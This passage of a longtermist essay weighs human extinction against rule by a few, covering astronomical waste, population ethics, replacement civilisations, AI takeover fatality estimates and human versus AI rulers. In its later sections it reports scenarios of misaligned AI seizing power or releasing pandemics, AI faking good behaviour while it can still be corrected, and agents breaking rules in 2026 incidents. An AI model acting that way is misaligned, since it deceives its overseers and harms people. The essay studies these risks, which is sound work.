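In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom extended the argument beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, whose energy nobody uses. Bostrom assumed that humanity's descendants could settle there. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. He estimated that it could support about 10³⁸ lives per century if minds could run on computers.

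The argument assumes that a good life has the same value wherever and whenever someone lives it, and that more good lives make the world better. If people live for a hundred years, each second of delay in settling the supercluster then means about 30 trillion fewer biological human lives. Bostrom still considered reducing existential risk more important than speeding up technological progress, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of that time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

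Nobody knows whether people can settle other galaxies, but no known law of physics rules it out. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, argues that it would take only fast spacecraft and machines that can copy themselves from local materials. He regards the self-copying machines as the harder part. With them, each settlement could build the spacecraft for the next, so expansion would take few resources from Earth. Someone who thinks this is impossible can still use Parfit's version of the argument, which relies only on humanity's future on Earth.

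The premise that humanity would last for billions of years is more open to doubt. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the greater the danger humanity faces, the less reducing it may be worth. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same, *r*, in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …, which adds up to (1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, removing all of it from the present century raises the expected number from four to five. If the risk is 1%, doing so raises it from 99 to 100. In both cases the gain is one century, which is valuable but not astronomical.

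Bostrom's conclusion holds if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk later falls almost to nothing. If the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century after that, humanity can expect about a million more centuries if it survives this one. Removing the 20% risk would add 200,000 centuries in expectation. Settling many star systems might bring the later risk down that far, since no single war or plague could reach them all, but a hostile AI could follow people from star to star. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that some calculations assume that an action today lowers the risk in all later centuries, and that some leave out changes in population size. Correcting these mistakes lowers the value of preventing extinction, but also that of preventing a permanent tyranny, since a tyranny cannot outlast the people living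 under it.

### Whose lives count

Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Almost all of the loss from extinction is then the wellbeing that later generations would have had. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, calls this reasoning "Opportunity Cost" and notes that it makes survival good only while happy lives outweigh unhappy ones. Parfit also mentioned losses other than happiness, such as science, art and moral progress that humanity may have barely begun. Someone who cares mainly about those losses has less reason to mind whether the future holds trillions of people or only billions.

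On person-affecting views, only effects on particular people matter. Never being born harms nobody, because there is nobody to harm, so extinction is bad only for the people who die or suffer in it. The 99% war is therefore nearly as bad as the total war, and there would be little wrong with extinction if everyone freely stopped having children and the last people grew old in comfort. However, Bostrom pointed out that technology might one day let people live for thousands of years. If so, people alive today could each lose far more than a few decades to extinction, and they would also have a strong interest in that technology arriving soon.

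Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known objection to person-affecting views. Suppose a government uses up the world's resources, and people two hundred years later live badly as a result. The policy also affected who met whom and which children they had, so the people who live badly would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy harmed none of them, yet most people think it was wrong. Likewise, anyone born centuries into a world dictatorship would probably not have existed without it, so a strict person-affecting view reduces the loss from tyranny as well as the loss from extinction. Adopting such a view therefore does not by itself justify switching from one problem to the other.

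Many people also think it is wrong to create a child who will have a miserable life, but see no duty to create a happy one. Taken strictly, this asymmetry makes extinction look attractive. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future and 1% of them will be miserable. The ten billion miserable lives would count against survival, while the 990 billion happy ones would not count in its favor. Few people accept that conclusion. One way to avoid it is to let happy lives make up for miserable ones in the same future, even if nobody has a duty to create happy people. Another is to treat the asymmetry as a rule about what parents owe their children, which need not determine whether a whole future is good or bad.

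People with suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some of them ask whether anyone would accept a week of the worst possible torture in return for any amount of later pleasure. If not, perhaps no number of happy lives can justify a future that contains such torture. A common reply is that people cannot imagine very large amounts of happiness, so their refusal is weak evidence. People also accept tiny risks of an agonising death for small pleasures, such as when they drive to a restaurant. This makes it hard to claim that extreme suffering outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, but someone can still give suffering much more weight than happiness.

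### Could survival be worse than extinction?

Humanity's survival might be bad in expectation even if happiness and suffering count equally. People already kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on crowded industrial farms. If humanity's descendants settled other planets, they could take farms and wild animals with them. They might also create software that can suffer, and not notice or care that it does. Anyone who expects such suffering to outweigh the good in the future should think extinction would prevent more harm than it caused.

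Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz reply in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that powerful future beings will probably care about some of the things we value, or about things we are indifferent to. They are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad, so far more effort would go into creating happiness than misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the argument that humanity should survive simply to keep its options open, so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. This is because the worst futures would mostly be in the hands of indifferent or malicious rulers, who would make worse decisions than people today.

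This reply works better against deliberate cruelty than against neglect. Hardly anyone who eats chicken wants chickens to suffer, but farms that make them suffer exist because they produce cheap meat. The reply therefore depends on future beings putting enough effort into creating good lives to outweigh the suffering they cause unintentionally. That seems more likely than not, since their best ways to make food and do work would not involve pain. But someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness could reasonably disagree.

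Even a suffering-focused view does not automatically favour extinction. If only humans died, wild animals would go on starving and catching diseases, and the one species that might someday help them would be gone. Other civilisations might also settle the planets that humans would have settled, and treat the inhabitants worse than humans would have.

### Replacement civilisations

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers how the value of preventing extinction depends on whether another civilisation would replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Either replacement civilisation would use the resources that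 humans would have used.

With both chances at one half, the region stays empty only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If a replacement is exactly as good as a human civilisation, human extinction destroys only a quarter of the long-term value it seemed to. Preventing it is therefore worth 75% less, which is MacAskill's example figure. More generally, let *p* be the chance that another Earth species replaces humanity, *q* the chance that aliens do if no Earth species does, and *v* the value of a replacement as a fraction of a human civilisation's. The share of the future's value lost is then 1 − *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

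The chance that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth depends partly on what killed the humans. A virus that infected only people would leave apes, elephants and crows alive, so the argument applies most strongly to the graduate's job in pandemic prevention. New species would have time to evolve, since Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion years, according to an estimate used in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). But Forethought's *Better Futures* concedes in a footnote that the most likely causes of the end of intelligent life on Earth would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

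Whether that is long enough depends on how hard it is for technological intelligence to evolve. Hanson and colleagues use a model in which life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would on average take much longer than a planet remains habitable, so only a few lucky planets complete them all. If the step from clever animals to civilisation takes 5.4 billion years on average, roughly Earth's whole habitable lifespan, the chance of a repeat within 1.1 billion years is only about 18%, and it is lower if the average wait is longer. Our own evolution is weak evidence that the step is easy, because only a species that had made it could ask the question. But problem-solving and tool use have evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses, which suggests that at least part of the step is not so hard.

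A new species would also have to avoid destroying itself. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, says that human extinction would improve the odds of Earth's life surviving only if the chance that a new intelligent species evolves, multiplied by the chance that it survives its own dangers, exceeds the chance that humans survive. If a new species has a 60% chance of evolving and either species would have an 80% chance of surviving, the odds are 80% with humans and 48% without them. By Bostrom's exchange rate of one percentage point of existential risk for over ten million years of delay, waiting 100 million years for the new species would also lose up to a tenth of the future's value.

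The figure for aliens rests on even less evidence, since nobody has seen any. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, in a universe without expanding aliens, more than 99% of advanced life would probably arise later than humans, which makes humans look surprisingly early. Expanding civilisations would explain this, because they would fill the universe and leave later species nowhere to arise. On this model, they already control 40–50% of space, and humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. We would not see them yet because they travel so fast that their light reaches a place only shortly before they do. But humans might look early for another reason, such as planets around small, long-lived stars being unsuitable for life.

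Olson reaches a similar conclusion using the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule about probability that favours theories on which beings like us are more likely to exist. It therefore favours a universe full of life, though not so full that aliens would already have taken over our galaxy. If civilisations expand at speed *v* and light travels at *c*, Olson calculates a chance of 1 − *v*³/*c*³ that at least one of them is visible from Earth, which is 87.5% if they expand at half the speed of light. A rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, treats humanity as a random draw from a group of similar civilisations and gives somewhat less hopeful predictions. By contrast, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which Ord wrote with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, replaces single guesses about the origin of life with wide ranges and finds a large probability of little or no alien life, even using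 optimistic estimates from earlier research. MacAskill's 50% is a reasonable compromise between these results, but no observation supports it.

Multiplying the two chances can also be a mistake, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance each for Earth and for aliens, or hard, with a 10% chance each. Each chance averages 50%, so multiplying the chances of failure gives a 25% chance that the region stays empty, but the correct figure is 41%. If intelligence never evolved again on Earth, that would be evidence that it is rare, and in this example it should lower the chance of aliens from 50% to 18%. MacAskill states his alien figure for that case, and he avoids the mistake if the figure already takes this evidence into account.

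The assumption of equal value matters just as much. These are the results for different combinations:

| Chance of another Earth species | Chance of aliens otherwise | Value of a replacement, compared with humans | Long-term value lost through extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Equal | 25% |
| 18% | 50% | Equal | 41% |
| 18% | 18% | Equal | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | Half | 63% |
| 18% | 18% | Half | 84% |
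| 50% | 50% | One and a half times | A gain of 13% |

MacAskill assumes that replacements would be as good as humans, but he does not insist on it, and he suspects that most of his readers think aliens and other species would do worse. He directs the assumption at people who work on extinction because they believe nobody can predict whether one future civilisation would be better than another. If they are right, they have no basis for preferring humans to a replacement, and they should accept a discount like his 75%. If they say that humans would do better, they are predicting a civilisation's quality from who controls it, so they can hardly dismiss work on power concentration on the grounds that such predictions are impossible.

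The discount doesn't apply to the eight billion deaths, and a quarter of an astronomical number is still astronomical. It matters only when comparing extinction with something else that would affect the far future, such as a lasting tyranny. A 75% discount is probably too large, because it relies on a generous view of how easily intelligence evolves and a neutral view of what that intelligence would do. A discount of a third seems easier to defend, though a much higher or lower figure could also be reasonable.

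### Extinction through AI takeover

If misaligned AI killed everyone, it would probably settle the galaxy, as MacAskill assumed in his figures for 2100, and it might keep aliens from settling there. The long-term loss would therefore depend on how good the AI civilisation was compared with a human one.

Extinction through AI could be much worse or much better than extinction through a virus, depending on the AI systems that replaced us. If they felt nothing and filled the galaxy with factories of no value to anyone, all the future's value would be lost, because no better species could ever take their place. A virus would destroy only a quarter of that value on MacAskill's figures. But if the AI systems had rich and happy lives that were 90% as valuable as human ones, the takeover would destroy only a tenth of the future's value. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can be conscious or what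 they would want if they ruled.

The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover that leaves humans alive but powerless. The AI civilisation would get most of the resources whether or not humans survived, so someone who cares mainly about the far future should regard the two kinds of takeover as almost equally bad. Human survival matters most for the people alive at the time.

### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

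Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would destroy all life that began on Earth. It would take the land and energy that people need, much as builders flatten an anthill on a construction site.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts this if the AI is completely indifferent, but he doubts that it would be. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them. It might care because of something it picked up in training, or because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing them.

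Greenblatt thinks such a small motive is about 85% likely to exist, but he lists reasons why it might not be enough. An impatient AI might object to even a month's delay. If many AI systems were racing each other to expand, none of them might be able to spare humans without falling behind. An AI might also never get round to sparing them, since people and organisations often neglect their smallest priorities even when these would take little effort or money. He puts the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction at 15%.

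A small motive would also do little to protect people during the takeover. AI systems not yet strong enough to win easily might release a pandemic to weaken resistance, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt adds 5% for extinction during a takeover and 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people, which brings his estimate of the chance of extinction given an AI takeover to about 25%. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average. In the 2026 discussion among longtermists, MacAskill was more hopeful, giving humanity perhaps an 80% chance of surviving a takeover until at least 2100.

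These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance of AI caring even a little at only 10–15%. He argued that if engineers had made AI care about actual humans, there would probably have been no takeover. An AI with a distorted version of that goal might prefer crude simulations of people who constantly praise it. He also doubted that aliens would insist on saving humans when an AI could offer them a trillion other happy beings. Putting his figure into Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about a quarter to roughly nine in ten.

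Sparing humans would take few resources, but that alone doesn't make AI systems likely to want to do it. Still, a 10–15% chance that they would want to seems too low for systems that learn from so much human writing, in which concern for human life is common. Extinction after an AI takeover is therefore a serious possibility but not nearly certain, so estimates of the risk of takeover should be higher than estimates of the risk of extinction through AI.

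Greenblatt thinks the disagreement should change few people's plans, since a takeover would be terrible even if everyone lived. That is true for someone who cares mainly about the far future. But for someone who counts only people alive today, the difference between half of humanity dying and nine-tenths dying is more than three billion lives, a strong reason to care about how a takeover might happen as well as whether it does.

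## How bad rule by a few would be

Extinction leaves everyone dead whatever its cause, but rule by a few could produce very different worlds. A dictator whom nobody could remove might torture his enemies for centuries, or he might end poverty. People disagree about how bad this outcome would be mostly because they expect different kinds of rulers.

### From cruelty to kindness

The worst rulers cause suffering on purpose. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's eight million people through executions, starvation and forced labour. A world regime that did the same today would kill about 1.6 billion. The Khmer Rouge needed peasants to grow rice and fell when Vietnam invaded, but a world ruler served by AI would not need human workers and would have no foreign army to fear. If software can be conscious, such a ruler could also create minds to torture, perhaps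 far more than there are people. A future like that could contain more misery than happiness, which would make it worse than extinction.

A ruler can also do enormous harm without hating anyone. He might force people off land he wants, as the United States did to Native Americans, or let his AI systems run billions of conscious programs without asking whether those programs suffer.

Suppose instead that the ruler gives everyone a good house, excellent medicine and a large income, and asks only that they keep out of politics. They might be happier than people in any democracy today. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would still call them unfree, because he thinks people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he still has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit suggests that free people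 can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, which nobody could do with this ruler. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters would count the ruler's power as bad only if it made people anxious or servile, or led to worse decisions.

Political equality would disappear too. Even if the ruler passed the same laws as a parliament would have, citizens would have no part in making them. Communities with unusual values would survive only if the ruler tolerated them. Moral progress would probably also slow. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse credit much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that argued, protested and went on strike on their own behalf, but strikes would put no pressure on a ruler whose machines did all the work.

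For people alive today, these losses are small compared with eight billion deaths, but over the long run, comfortable subjection could be almost as bad as extinction. If the ruler kept eight billion people happy on Earth but left the rest of the galaxy empty, anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste would conclude that nearly all of the future's value had been lost.

A wise and kind ruler might do better than voters. She could close every factory farm in a day, which no electorate has come close to doing. Chickens can't protest or vote, so democracy has done little for them. But her subjects would still depend on her staying kind and choosing a good successor.

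### Why the rulers might be bad

Ruthless people may be more likely to gain power. In 2019, the psychologist Karen Landay and colleagues combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. If the correlation were 0.1, we would expect someone five standard deviations above average in rising to the top to be only half a standard deviation above average in psychopathy. But seizing the world is very different from becoming a manager. It would require betraying colleagues and disempowering billions of people, which most decent people would refuse to do.

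Power may then make rulers worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put volunteers in charge of small groups and let them divide real money. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that shrank the group's total, and those with more followers and more options did this more often. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), however, found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. Dividing a few francs in a laboratory is very different from holding absolute power, so these results are weak evidence about dictators.

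Leopold II of Belgium is a closer match. At home he was a constitutional monarch, and Belgium extended the right to vote to many more people during his reign. In the Congo, which he ruled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and mutilated villagers to enforce rubber quotas, and historians think millions of people died. He ruled far more cruelly where nobody could stop him, although racism and distance also explain part of the difference.

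Some rulers give up power. Jerry Rawlings, who took over Ghana in a 1981 coup, restored elections in 1992 and left office in 2001. But he needed foreign lenders and the tolerance of his own people, and a ruler with obedient machines would need neither.

Even a well-meaning ruler may refuse to correct his mistakes. In 1959, during China's Great Leap Forward, the defence minister Peng Dehuai told Mao Zedong that the policy was going badly. Mao dismissed him and continued the policy, and tens of millions died in the famine. Voters also make terrible mistakes, but they can remove a government that won't admit it was wrong.

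### Would secure power make people kinder?

History may be a poor guide, because no ruler has ever been completely safe. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) imagines one person controlling an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. Past dictators feared rivals, relied on frightened advisers and needed their subjects' labour. Herd's ruler would have no rivals, and his ASI could give him honest advice and make everybody rich with almost no effort on his part. Herd thinks power this secure would make most people who held it kinder over time.

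He starts by claiming that nearly everyone feels more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that competition and fear bring out the worst in them. He attributes most of the suffering under dictators to incompetence, ignorance and greed. One of his examples is a Soviet regional boss who promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with an honest ASI would not believe such a promise.

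A typical ruler would also have centuries to think, and critics could insult him without endangering him. Herd expects him to eventually let others live freely and well, while keeping plenty for his own projects. Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. The very bad results could happen if a sadist gained control.

One reader replied that this amounted to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that decent people don't hurt others even when they would gain by it, so rulers who tortured for profit were already bad people and would go on hurting others for pleasure. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose ASI could produce anything, and that even among the powerful, most people have more empathy than sadism.

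Herd is right that abundance would remove some motives for cruelty, such as the need for forced labour to collect rubber. But ideology, revenge and the wish for admiration don't depend on scarcity. The Nazis went on murdering Jews even when they were desperately short of workers, so greed alone cannot explain the Holocaust. Rulers can also reject the truth when they hear it, as Mao did when he dismissed Peng. Herd replies that a ruler who wanted flattery from his ASI would have to ask for it, and would remember having asked. But Mao presumably remembered dismissing Peng, so such a memory may not make a ruler accept the truth.

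Comfort could also make a ruler complacent. People often re-examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and someone who can have any pleasure on request may never feel the need to. He would quite possibly become neither kinder nor crueller, and simply lose interest in everybody else. Herd considers all this too uncertain to bet the future on. He prefers a single ruler mainly when the alternative is a world in which many people control AI that can invent new weapons.

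### Would a ruler run out of selfish wants?

Another argument for optimism doesn't require the ruler's character to improve. After AGI, the people who make society's decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. One person can enjoy only so much wealth, so a ruler with even a weak wish to do good should use nearly all the rest for that.

Suppose a ruler gets less satisfaction from each extra unit of resources he spends on himself, but the same satisfaction from each unit he spends on good causes. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. For example, if he has *R* units and spends *x* of them on himself and the rest on good causes, his satisfaction might be 90 ln(*x*) + (*R* − *x*). One more unit for himself adds about 90/*x*, and one more unit for good causes always adds 1. If he has more than 90 units, he therefore spends 90 on himself and gives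 away the rest, however rich he becomes.

The result depends on the shape of both preferences. The second row below uses 9 ln(*x*) + ln(*R* − *x*), so that both kinds of satisfaction level off:

| The ruler's preferences | Share spent on doing good with 100 units | Share spent on doing good with a million units |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish wants level off, the wish to do good doesn't | 10% | 99.991% |
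| Both level off | 10% | 10% |
| Neither levels off, and selfish wants are stronger | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish wants level off, but a stronger wish for monuments doesn't | 0% | 0% |

Selfish wants may have no limit. Someone could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. Forethought also mentions people who might collect galaxies, want ever more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

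Today's billionaires look most like the second row of the table. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so their giving is about 6% of that income. In a discussion of *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, one participant cited a 2023 Forbes count showing that the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6% of their combined net worth. Another pointed out that a reasonable fraction of very rich people have promised most of their money to charity. A world ruler might be one of the generous ones, but these averages are a reason not to expect it.

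Even a generous ruler could waste nearly everything if his moral views were wrong. He might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. To avoid this, he would have to want whatever is actually good, even if it differed from what he now believes. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people want this. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and a ruler could use a superintelligent adviser the same way.

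The ruler might still end up with the right values if long reflection led everyone to the same ones. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought it would, and concluded that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse are sceptical. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien to the ruler that he ignores them or prefers not to learn them. If there are none, two people who start with slightly different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two rulers who wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest.

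The argument is stronger when people ask for little. A ruler who controlled a galaxy could look after everybody on Earth with a tiny share of his resources, like the AI systems in Greenblatt's argument, so even a weak concern for people could be enough. This makes comfortable subjection more likely than mass starvation, but it gives little reason to think he would use the rest of the galaxy well.

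### Human rulers and AI rulers

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a human dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI, though people usually assume the opposite. He first observes that AI models were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. AI companies reward their models for being helpful and kind, and they can monitor a model's behaviour far more closely than society can monitor a person's.

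The comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, because the average AI and the average human might not. Suppose that 80% of possible AI systems have values that would lead to a future worth 90 points, and the other 20% would lead to one worth nothing. The average AI scores 72. Human values vary less, and the average human scores 50. If only the AI systems with worthless values would seize power, an AI takeover scores 0 while a human takeover might score 30, even though the average AI scores higher than the average human.

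Davidson thinks this goes too far. In his view, whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects law and property, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. Engineers might fail to make AI deferential but still succeed in making it kind. If deference and kindness were unrelated, the AI in charge would still score 72. Davidson thinks they are somewhat related, since a failure in one part of training suggests problems in the other.

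The same step lowers Davidson's opinion of human rulers. He thinks the people who would seize the world are likely to be self-obsessed, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might waste the galaxy, but would be less likely to torture anyone out of spite. He also expects AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, though a human who took AI advice could avoid them too. He concedes that a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat others, which is close to Herd's point.

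Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong doubted that kind behaviour is good evidence of kind values. A capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to behave well while its makers can still change it. Training would then reward the good behaviour whatever the goal behind it. AI systems have also learned goals their makers never intended, such as recognising the rulers in medical pictures instead of the tumours. One reader accepted Davidson's conclusion if alignment is easy, but expected newer training methods to make alignment harder.

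Another objection was that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants everyone else dead. Someone replied that Hitler spared people partly because he needed them, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. The objector answered that most non-physical human desires involve other people, including the desire to make them cower, and that survivors have some chance of a better future. A dictator might find AI companions just as satisfying, but many people would probably still want human company.

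Cruelty might also be limited to the ruler's surroundings, because few people have strong wishes about what happens in other galaxies. A human dictator could then make life terrible for everyone near him while most of the universe turned out fairly well. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might send machines to store all the energy they could reach, which would leave distant galaxies with nobody in them.

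The Hugging Face attack and the other AI incidents of summer 2026 weaken Davidson's premise that current models are kind and cooperative. The agents broke rules but showed no sign of sadism, so the incidents are strong evidence against AI respecting limits but weaker evidence against its goodwill toward people. On Davidson's reasoning, this raises the likelihood of an AI takeover more than its severity.

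They also fit a danger he had mentioned. He wrote that future models would spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success, and might acquire drives such as finishing work quickly or using resources efficiently. An AI that cared mostly about such things could fill the future with activity that has almost no value for anyone. Davidson suggested training coding AIs alongside simulated colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading them on kindness. On 80,000 Hours, MacAskill also argued that shaping an AI's character could improve the world it made if it took over, since some misaligned goals are much better than others.

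The average human takeover still looks less bad than the average AI takeover. A human ruler would probably want other people to exist and would know roughly what a good life is for them. But the worst human takeovers look worse than the worst AI takeovers, because humans are more likely to be cruel on purpose, so someone who gives extreme suffering much more weight than happiness could reasonably share Davidson's conclusion.

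### What the alternative would be worth

The loss from rule by a few is the difference in value between that future and the one that distributed power would have produced, which may not be the best possible one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and argues that very few futures qualify.

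MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world of a hundred billion happy people who live as they please, without war or needless suffering. Such a world could still miss most of the value that was possible. If it is better for more happy people to exist, a hundred billion is tiny compared with what the galaxy could support. Its citizens might treat conscious software as property. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, or let whoever reaches other stars first keep them. Forethought therefore treats value as a product of many factors. A civilisation that scores 80% on each of ten factors achieves about 11% of the value of the best future (0.8 to the tenth power).

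Small changes to this model have huge effects. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with two hundred factors, the same 80% scores would give a future worth less than a billionth of a billionth of the best one. It says improving the future would then be astronomically more important than surviving. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers. Some factors may add to each other instead of multiplying, and nobody knows how many there are.

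If the happy world is worth less than half the best future, one should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to the certainty of the happy world. Many people will find that hard to accept, and for them the baseline is much higher. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warned that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak, because it could still be far better than the present.

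MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. This average includes futures under dictators, so if rule by a few is worse than distributed power, a future with distributed power must be worth somewhat more than the average.

The main advantage of distributed power is that people can trade. Forethought gives the example of a majority who want an ordinary utopia and a minority who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. A small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. If one person in a thousand would end up with those views, a group of ten randomly chosen rulers would have about a 1% chance of including one.

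Without trade, distributing power may help less than it seems to. If a moral view's success is proportional to the resources it controls, then a guaranteed thousandth of the galaxy is worth as much to it, on average, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the whole galaxy. By that measure, dividing the galaxy equally is as good as giving it all to a dictator chosen at random. Distribution is still better for goals that need few resources, such as preserving a particular religion or ecosystem. Dictators are also unlikely to be a random sample of people.

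People can also agree to pay for things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who care somewhat about a shared moral cause, such as ending factory farming, but more about their own pleasures. Suppose a thousand such people have one unit of money each. Each gets 1 point of satisfaction from spending her unit on herself, and 0.01 points from every unit that anyone spends on the cause. If they decide separately, each spends on herself and gets 1 point. If they all agree to fund the cause, each gets 10. A dictator with the same preferences and all thousand units would get 1,000 points from spending on himself and only 10 from funding the cause, so he wouldn't fund it.

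Distributed power could still produce a terrible future. Majorities can ban what minorities value, and groups that bargain can also threaten each other. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out such threats could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. Several rulers might also threaten one another, whereas a single ruler would have no rivals to threaten.

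The kind of ruler who takes over matters more when the baseline, a future with distributed power, is worth little. Suppose that the best future is worth 100 points, an empty one 0, and the baseline 10. A lasting dictatorship has a 10% chance of a wise ruler, worth 40 points, a 5% chance of a cruel one, worth −50, and an 85% chance of comfortable subjection, worth 3. The average is about 4 points, so dictatorship loses about 6, compared with 10 for extinction if no other civilisation replaces humanity. Raising the chance of a cruel ruler from 1% to 10%, the lowest and highest figures in Herd's range, raises the loss from 3.8 points to 8.6. With a baseline of 80 points, the same change would raise the loss only from 73.8 to 78.6.

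## Whether either outcome can be undone

Nobody could reverse human extinction, because nobody would be left to try, although another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place. A dictatorship would leave billions of people alive who might one day bring it down. Even the most durable empires have fallen so far, but advanced AI might change this by protecting rulers from most of the things that ended past regimes.

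### What "permanent" means

Some situations are permanent because nobody can leave them. Extinction is one, and another would be a world where AI systems enforced a constitution so well that even the people who wrote it could no longer repeal it. In other cases escape is possible, but nobody with power wants it. A dictator who could hold free elections but never does traps his subjects just as effectively. A situation can also end and still have lasting effects. If a dictator fell after thirty years but had already given most of the galaxy to his friends, that decision might matter for billions of years.

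In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in broadly enough to cover all these cases. Lock-in of a feature of society happens at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that before AGI arrives, any of ten ideologies might end up ruling the world, and once it exists, only two have a real chance. The arrival of AGI would then be a lock-in event, even if the two went on competing for centuries.

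Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because it depends on who is trying to make the change. If a ruler created citizens who never wanted to rebel, it would be hard to say whether they could. Another definition, one of several in *What is lock-in*, requires only that some property of the world will very probably last for a very long time. This could exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts, because only the cycle itself would last.

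MacAskill considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state with no way out, which poorly describes a dictator who could give up power but chooses not to. In his Forethought essay, he looks for events that could easily have gone differently, have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the distant future to be. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after AGI, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the distant future might still differ from the one Chinese dominance would have produced.

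### How dictatorships have ended

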